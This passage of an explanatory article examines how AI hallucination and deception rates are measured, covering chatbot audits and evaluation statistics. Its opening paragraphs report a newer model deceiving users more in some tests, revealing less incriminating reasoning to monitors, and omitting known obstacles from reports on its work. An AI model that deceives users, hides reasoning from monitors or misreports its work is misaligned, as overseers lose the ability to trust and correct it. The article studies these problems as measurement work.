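Deception in live traffic fell by about four fifths, while three of the artificial tests got worse. Both results can be right if the situations in those tests are rare. If the user forgot to attach an image in one conversation in 1,000, a rise in deception from 34% to 54% in those conversations would add only 0.02 percentage points to the live rate. But those users are still more likely to be deceived by the newer model.

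The figures from live use depend on automatic monitors that read the model's written reasoning. These monitors are likely to miss more deception if a new model reveals less in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Models can also mislead without stating anything false. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work.

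Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to predict such changes by replaying past conversations with GPT-5.5. It had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each conversation and labelled the replies automatically. It also had GPT-5.5 write new replies, so that any distortion from the replay would affect both models. The comparison predicted about 30% fewer false reports of completed work and 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty.

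OpenAI tested the method by comparing the replayed GPT-5.5 with the real one, and the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. Some of that error should cancel out when both models go through the same replay, but a predicted change of 10% is small in comparison. A replay also cannot show how users would have reacted to the new model earlier in the conversation.

Invented facts are the hardest category to measure this way, and OpenAI acknowledges that its judge for them has lower precision. An earlier version of the method suggested that GPT-5.5 invented facts more often than GPT-5.4. But OpenAI suspected that its process for anonymizing conversations caused false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, which could explain the apparent increase.

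### Legal research tools

Outside auditors usually can't see live traffic, but they can test a finished product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without a legal database, about 200 legal questions. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

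LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but its Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the test questions. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33%. Both tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general chatbot, which did so on 43%, but much more often than a lawyer would expect from the advertisement.

Taken literally, the advertisement meant only that the linked citations would be real. A tool can meet that standard and still cite a real case for something the court never decided. On HalluHard, models with web search often made the same kind of error.

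A second Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also had a hallucination rate of 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. These rates apply to the 2024 products and don't measure how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary legal work, because Magesh and colleagues included difficult questions, some with false premises.

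### Invented citations in court

Court records document some instances of lawyers relying on invented cases. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

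The tracker's total is cumulative, so it would have risen even if new cases had become rarer. Its eightfold rise therefore doesn't show that language models now invent citations eight times as often. The tracker added about 1,400 cases in the latest year, at least seven times as many as in the year before.

Even that increase does not show how often models hallucinate. A case enters the tracker only if a lawyer uses AI, the model invents a citation, the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it, and the tracker's editors learn of it. Suppose three times as many filings involve AI, opponents and judges notice twice as large a share of the invented citations, and the editors learn of twice as large a share of those. The annual count would rise twelvefold even if the models and the lawyers' checking stayed the same. If the count rose only sevenfold under these conditions, AI-assisted filings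 would have become about 40% less likely to contain an invented citation that the lawyer missed.

To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI, including those without errors. Dividing by all court filings would not work, because most of any change in the result could come from more lawyers adopting AI. Also, if better models lead lawyers to check less, more inventions could reach the courts even though the models produce fewer.

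The tracker does show that some fabrications get past lawyers and cause harm. It is also a useful source of examples for testing new models, though these examples have the same bias as the conversations that ChatGPT users flag.

### Questions about voting

Several organizations tested chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), which put real voters' questions to seven products. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI.

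| Study | Answers tested | Counted as errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | election questions | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| ISD, September | generic voting questions in English | inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| IFPG, October | voting logistics | inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |

The two studies with similar questions and definitions got similar results. Including ISD's incomplete and unclear answers raises its rate from 12% to 29%.

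In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product received the same number of voting questions, the other four averaged about 7%, and the overall rate of 13.9% weights all seven products equally. But voters don't use them equally. If ChatGPT received 80% of voters' questions and the others shared the rest evenly, voters would get wrong or outdated information about 11% of the time.

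Anthropic disputed the result for Claude because the researchers had collected part of their data through its API, the interface for software developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that its internal study had found Claude's answers similar through the API and the web interface. An unpublished internal study is weaker evidence than published data would be. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) had already noted, about an earlier test, that querying chatbots through APIs is not exactly how people use them.

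The dispute matters because voters use the app rather than the API. If the app's search tool or election safeguards prevent errors, tests through the API overstate the error rate voters encounter. The tests could also understate that rate, for example if the app uses a weaker model. Researchers could settle the question by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and hiding the source of each answer from the graders.

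When asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted its answer could have missed the chance to register.

IFPG's finding of errors in one in ten ChatGPT answers does not necessarily conflict with the error rate of less than 1% that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2 on current events, because IFPG measured errors per answer and OpenAI measured them per claim. At an error rate of 1% per claim, about 10% of answers with ten claims would contain an error. This does not show that the two results agree, since the tests used different questions and took place ten months apart.

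### Products that change from day to day

Most audits test each product over a short period, but for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated the answers by hand and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

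Repeating a test daily guards against mistaking chance for improvement, which is easy to do with a single test before and after an update. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on 30% of days. If it is asked once before and once after an update that changed nothing, there is still a 21% chance that it will answer wrongly the first time and correctly the second. Outside researchers also find it hard to tell whether a new answer reflects chance, different search results or an unannounced change to the product.

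The information a chatbot finds can also get worse while the model stays the same. According to NPR, political campaigns now write web pages specifically so that chatbots will repeat them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor run by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading chatbots returned false claims on 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. OpenAI reported large improvements with GPT-5 that same month. Both results can be true because NewsGuard's covers ten products on news, while OpenAI's covers only its own models on typical prompts. Together they show that progress on typical prompts does not necessarily extend to news.

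### Harder questions for better models

People may also be more willing to ask a chatbot harder questions once it has proved reliable on easier ones. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters using chatbots to research minor local races that get little news coverage, where a chatbot has less information to draw on.

In the invented example below, a new model makes errors half as often as the old one on both easy and hard questions. People then ask it three times as many questions, and a larger share of them are hard.

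| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 2,400 |
| Errors on easy questions | 18 (2%) | 24 (1%) |
| Hard questions | 100 | 600 |
| Errors on hard questions | 20 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| All errors | 38 (3.8%) | 84 (2.8%) |

The error rate per answer falls by about a quarter, while the total number of errors more than doubles. A benchmark with the original mix of questions would show the rate falling by half, to 1.9%, which accurately describes the model but not the errors users encounter. If half of the 3,000 new questions were hard, the rate per answer would also rise, to 5.5%.

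More errors in total do not necessarily leave people worse informed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a local candidate might otherwise have relied on a worse source, or voted without knowing anything about the candidate. To tell whether error rates changed because the models improved or because people used them differently, a developer can grade old and new models on both last year's questions and this year's. It can then publish the error rates alongside the number of questions people asked.

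## How small evaluation sets weaken the claim

A developer who says a new model hallucinates less than an old one is making a claim about questions in general. Grading both models on the same test shows only which did better on that sample of questions. With a few hundred questions, chance alone can produce a difference as large as many of the improvements researchers report.

### A fall from 20% to 15%

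Suppose a developer puts 200 questions to the old model and 200 different ones to the new model. People check every answer and find hallucinations in 20% of the old model's answers and 15% of the new model's. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies from one sample to the next, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the fall of 5 points has an interval from −2.4 to 12.4 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true change. This one allows for a small rise in hallucinations as well as for a fall of more than half.

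A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. If the true fall is 5 points, this study has a power of only 26%. For 80% power, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 900

where 1.96 corresponds to the 95% confidence level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The size of the effect enters as a square, so detecting a fall half as large, from 20% to 17.5%, takes about 3,800 questions per model.

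The standard error formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If 100 answers contain no hallucinations, it gives √(0 × 1/100) = 0, which implies that the model never hallucinates. But a model with a true hallucination rate of 3% would still produce 100 answers without a hallucination about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* used a judge that matched human labels on all 200 examples. By the same reasoning, that judge could still disagree with people on up to 1.5% of similar examples.

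Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula that remains reliable in small samples. For a model that makes no errors on 100 questions, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%. For the comparison with 200 questions per model, an interval built from Wilson's formula is almost the same as the usual one, so a better formula does not make up for having too few questions.

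### What pairing gains

Giving both models the same 200 questions ensures that neither gets an easier set. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. In each row below, the old model gets 40 questions wrong and the new one 30.

| Both wrong | Only the old model wrong | Only the new model wrong | 95% interval for the fall, in points | Questions for 80% power |
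|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 24 | −2.4 to 12.4 | about 900 |
| 15 | 25 | 15 | −1.2 to 11.2 | about 620 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 0.7 to 9.3 | about 310 |

The first row is what one would expect if the models' errors were unrelated, and pairing then gains nothing. In the last row, the models share most of their errors. The standard error is

√((15 + 5)/200 − 0.05²)/√200 ≈ 0.022

and the interval no longer includes zero. The new model corrected 15 errors and introduced five. If each of these 20 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Amatya and colleagues used for their short questions.

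Pairing should help most when comparing two versions of the same model, which is the comparison a developer needs, because the versions usually share many errors. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this gain requires no extra questions. In Miller's example, a paired test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, assuming that the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and that a model always gets the same score on a given question.

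A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this second kind of noise. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. More answers per question would help little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

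### Many claims from few answers

Long answers don't fully make up for a small sample, because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that knows little about Mary Anning, for example, is likely to make several mistakes in her biography. Fifty answers with 64 claims each, about the length of the answers in the Gemma experiment, therefore provide less evidence than 3,200 independent claims would.

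The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 when claims from the same answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 when each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. With m claims per answer, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ = 1 + 63 × 0.1 = 7.3

If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,200 claims carry as much information as about 440 independent ones (3,200/7.3). For a hallucination rate of 20%, the margin of error is then 3.7 points, instead of the 1.4 points calculated by assuming the claims are independent. Longer answers would barely help, because at this ρ, 50 answers can never carry more information than 50/0.1 = 500 independent claims.

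Checking fewer claims per answer, across more answers, is better. If annotators check eight random claims from each of 400 answers, they still label 3,200 claims, but the design effect is 1.7, so the labels are equivalent to about 1,880 independent ones.

The Gemma experiment used 999 prompts, so its samples were large even after this adjustment. At the same ρ, each model's answers would be equivalent to about 8,700 independent claims, and the fall in the default hallucination rate from 27.5% to 24.9% would have an interval from 1.3 to 3.9 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although the interval does not account for grading errors by Gemini.

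Questions can also depend on one another, for instance when a benchmark takes several from the same article. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for which questions shared a passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates to generate school mathematics problems affects the variation in scores. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

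Methods that estimate the dependence from the test itself did better but still fell short of the intended 95%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating ρ in advance from other questions. Those questions have to be similar to the ones in the test, because ρ was about 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template but usually below 0.05 for programming tasks from the same software project.

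### Correlations over a handful of models

Researchers often support a metric with its correlation with human judgement across several models. Here the sample size is the number of models, however many answers each one gave. If a proxy correlates at 0.8 with the true hallucination rate over six models, the usual method first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

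½·ln((1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8)) ≈ 1.10

The standard error on this scale is 1/√(6 − 3) ≈ 0.58, so the interval runs from −0.03 to 2.23. Converted back to a correlation, it runs from −0.03 to 0.98. Six models were too few in *Verify with Caution* because the data fit either an almost perfect proxy or one with no relation to the truth. With 30 models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.62 to 0.90.

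Correlations across single answers are easier to estimate, but validation studies are often small. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores over 50 pairs, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.81. For statements that the source does not support, the correlation was 0.60. The published p-value implies about 25 pairs, so the interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.80.

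This matters for the correlation bound derived earlier, under which an intervention is certain to improve the truth only if a² + b² exceeds 1, where a is the intervention's correlation with the proxy and b is the proxy's correlation with the truth. If b is 0.81, a must exceed 0.59, but if b is 0.50, a must exceed 0.87. A developer can't tell from fifty pairs which requirement applies.

### Adding human labels to detector scores

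A detector can score 10,000 claims overnight, while people may have time to label only 200. Several methods combine the detector's scores with the human labels, and they use the labels in different ways.

Suppose the detector flags 24% of the 10,000 claims. People label a random 200 and find 40 hallucinations, of which the detector had flagged 32, and 160 correct claims, of which it had flagged 16. Sensitivity is therefore 0.8 and the false-positive rate 0.1. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives

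h = (p − f)/(s − f) = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%

But both error rates come from small samples. With only 40 hallucinated items, sensitivity has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/40) ≈ 0.063, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to carry this uncertainty into the final estimate. In the notation used here, with n scored claims, m₁ labelled hallucinations and m₀ labelled correct claims, the variance of h is about

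[p(1 − p)/n + h²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00002, 0.00016 and 0.00036. Dividing their sum by 0.49 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.3 points, so the estimate is 20% plus or minus 6.5 points. Most of the error comes from the false-positive rate, and almost none comes from the 10,000 scores.

The 200 human labels alone give 40/200, also 20%, with a margin of 5.5 points, so the developer would have done better to ignore the detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which this happens. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A separate advantage of the correction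 is that it still works when the validation set has an unusually large share of hallucinations, as long as s and f are the same there as in the test.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a random sample. It starts from the human-labelled rate and uses the detector only to adjust for the luck of the draw:

h = human rate + λ·(detector's rate on all claims − detector's rate on the labelled claims)

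If the detector flagged 26% of the labelled claims but 24% of all claims, the labelled sample would probably contain slightly too many hallucinations, so the estimate should be a little below 20%. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that minimizes the error. Fiedler gives that value as about h(1 − h)J/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.61 here, so the estimate would be 20 − 0.61 × 2, or 18.8%.

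When the detector has scored many outputs, combining its scores with m human labels gives about the same precision as m/(1 − r²) human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the detector's labels and the human ones. For this detector, r is 0.66 and the margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 4.2. The table shows how many human labels alone would match the precision of 200 combined with each of three detectors, if the true rate were 20%.

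| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | r | 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, on 200 answers from Janiak and colleagues | 96% | 77% | 0.19 | about 210 |
| The invented detector | 80% | 10% | 0.66 | about 350 |
| GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA, from *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 99.5% | 8.5% | 0.82 | about 620 |

Automatic labels can agree with human labels often but correlate with them only weakly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), automatic labels matched human preferences between two answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which by this formula would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 3%. *The RAT* (2026) also found that when a judge has a high false-positive rate, large numbers of its labels can't replace even a modest number of human ones. Developers can sometimes get more information from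 the same judge by keeping its probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no, a choice that affects precision, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

Threshold tuning, which worked well in *Verify with Caution*, makes the detector's false alarms and misses cancel out on the labelled claims. For example, if the true hallucination rate is 20%, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has misses and false alarms that each equal 4% of claims, so the measured rate is also 20%. If a new model's true rate is 10% and the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 12.5%. The measured rate therefore falls by 7.5 percentage points, only three quarters of the true fall.

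### Fresh labels after training

All three methods can fail if the labels come from the old model. In the example of wrong dates and wrong explanations, a developer who applied the old error rates to the new score would estimate a rate of 12.6% instead of the true 22%. With the 200 labels described above, the 95% interval runs from 6.3% to 18.9%. It excludes the true rate because it accounts for chance variation in the old labels but not for a change in the detector's accuracy.

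A developer who first tests whether s has changed will probably miss a small drop if few hallucinations have been labelled. With 40 labelled hallucinations from each model, a drop from 0.8 to 0.5 would be statistically significant 84% of the time, but a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 only 18% of the time. Detecting the smaller drop 80% of the time takes about 290 hallucinations from each model. If 20% of claims are hallucinations, people would have to label about 1,450 claims per model to find that many. Those labels alone would give each model's hallucination rate to within about two percentage points, without any detector.

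On Fiedler's mathematics questions, a reassuring test result was misleading. The judge's J differed by only 0.03 between the two models (interval −0.14 to 0.08), which gave no sign that sharing one correction would cause a problem. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 5.7 points (interval 1.0 to 10.6), when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model estimated a gap of 0.8 points, with an interval that included the true value. On the biology questions, where the judge was poor, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals, and weakening the claim when these look bad.

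New labels are also needed when the judge's instructions change. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 900 question-answer pairs. Judges instructed to check faithfulness often flagged answers that people had labeled factually correct. Nearly all of the judges were less biased toward flagging when instructed to check factual correctness instead.

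### The best of many results

So far the developer has compared one old model with one new model, using one score. Real projects produce many versions and scores, and researchers tend to report the best score.

If twenty saved versions of a model all have a true hallucination rate of 20%, each rate measured on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. The lowest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-scoring version would appear to have a rate of about 14.7%. If all twenty versions answer the same questions and share errors as strongly as the models in the last row of the pairing table, the best-scoring version's measured rate is still about three points below the average.

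In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, handling bank queries and solving mathematics problems. The system kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the model worse, so many of the rewrites that seemed to help had scored well by chance.

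The remedy is to test the starting and final versions on items that were not used for selection. Hu and Tang found that 64 such items removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Such a test corrects the reported gain but does not improve the selection. The stricter rules they tried for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final models.

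Fresh questions can't help if the worse model scores higher. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a conventionally trained model scored higher for citing authentic statutes than one trained with a varying reward, but did worse on the legal task. A developer who chose between them by citation score would have picked the model that was worse at the legal task, however many questions the test had.

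Choosing among metrics has a similar effect. If a method changes nothing and a researcher tests it with 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Hallucination metrics overlap, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. Amatya and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Naming one main metric before the experiment avoids most of the problem.

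Training results also vary by chance, because each run starts from a different random seed. If three runs of the same method lower the hallucination rate by 1, 3 and 8 points, reporting only the best run gives a reduction of 8 points. The average reduction is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 13. Testing each model on more questions would not narrow this interval much, since the variation is between runs. Several of the training experiments described earlier, including the one that rewarded legal citations and the comparison of judges for Python code, used only one run per method.

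### A study that could validate a score for changes

These calculations don't establish whether a drop in a detector's score predicts a drop in hallucinations for a new method. Researchers need data from many interventions to test that, as in the pooled medical trials. A workable study might look like this.

1. Choose three base models and make ten changes to each, for 30 interventions in all. These should include new prompts, search tools, decoding methods and training methods. About ten of the 30 should involve training against the detector itself, some lightly and some heavily.
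2. Before collecting data, fix the detector, its threshold, the main outcome and the rule for choosing which saved version of a model to test.
3. Draw prompts at random from real use and split them. The detector scores answers to 2,000 prompts, and people check answers to others.
4. For each changed model, have people check four random claims from each of 250 answers. For each base model, use 1,000 answers, because an error in its rate would distort all ten comparisons.
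5. Mix the claims so that annotators know neither the model nor the detector's verdict, and have a second annotator repeat a share of them.

Step 3 splits the answers so that people and the detector check different ones. If they checked the same answers, a batch that happened to contain many false claims would raise both rates. The changes in the two rates would then appear to agree even if the detector could not predict the effect of any intervention.

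At a hallucination rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.1, four claims per answer give a design effect of 1.3. The standard error of each human-measured change is

√(0.16 × 1.3/1,000 + 0.16 × 1.3/4,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. This is precise enough if the true effects of the interventions vary by about 5 points. People would label 30 × 1,000 + 3 × 4,000 = 42,000 claims.

The researchers then plot the change in the true rate against the change in the score and fit a line. Suppose both changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, their correlation is 0.8, and the score falls by 4 points on average. Suppose also that the line predicts a fall in the true rate of 0.8 times the fall in the score. The interventions then scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 3 points. For a new intervention, the score must fall by at least 8 points before the 95% prediction interval contains only decreases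 in the true rate. That threshold is somewhat cautious because part of the scatter is sampling error in the human labels.

With six interventions and the same correlation, even a fall in the score from 24% to zero would not be enough.

The researchers should also fit the line without the ten interventions that involved training against the detector, then test how well it predicts the results of those ten. If true hallucination rates fell less in those ten than the line predicts, the detector may still be good for comparing prompts or search tools, but developers should not rely on it after using it as a reward. Human labelers should also count supported claims and refusals, so that a model that merely writes less isn't mistaken for one that is more accurate.

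A developer with a single new model does not need the full study and can compare the new model with the old one directly, using human labels. Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 20% to 15% with 80% power takes about 1,200 labelled claims per model, four from each of 300 answers. The full study needs as many labels as 17 or 18 of these comparisons, so it is worth the expense only if developers will use the detector to judge many more than 18 model changes.
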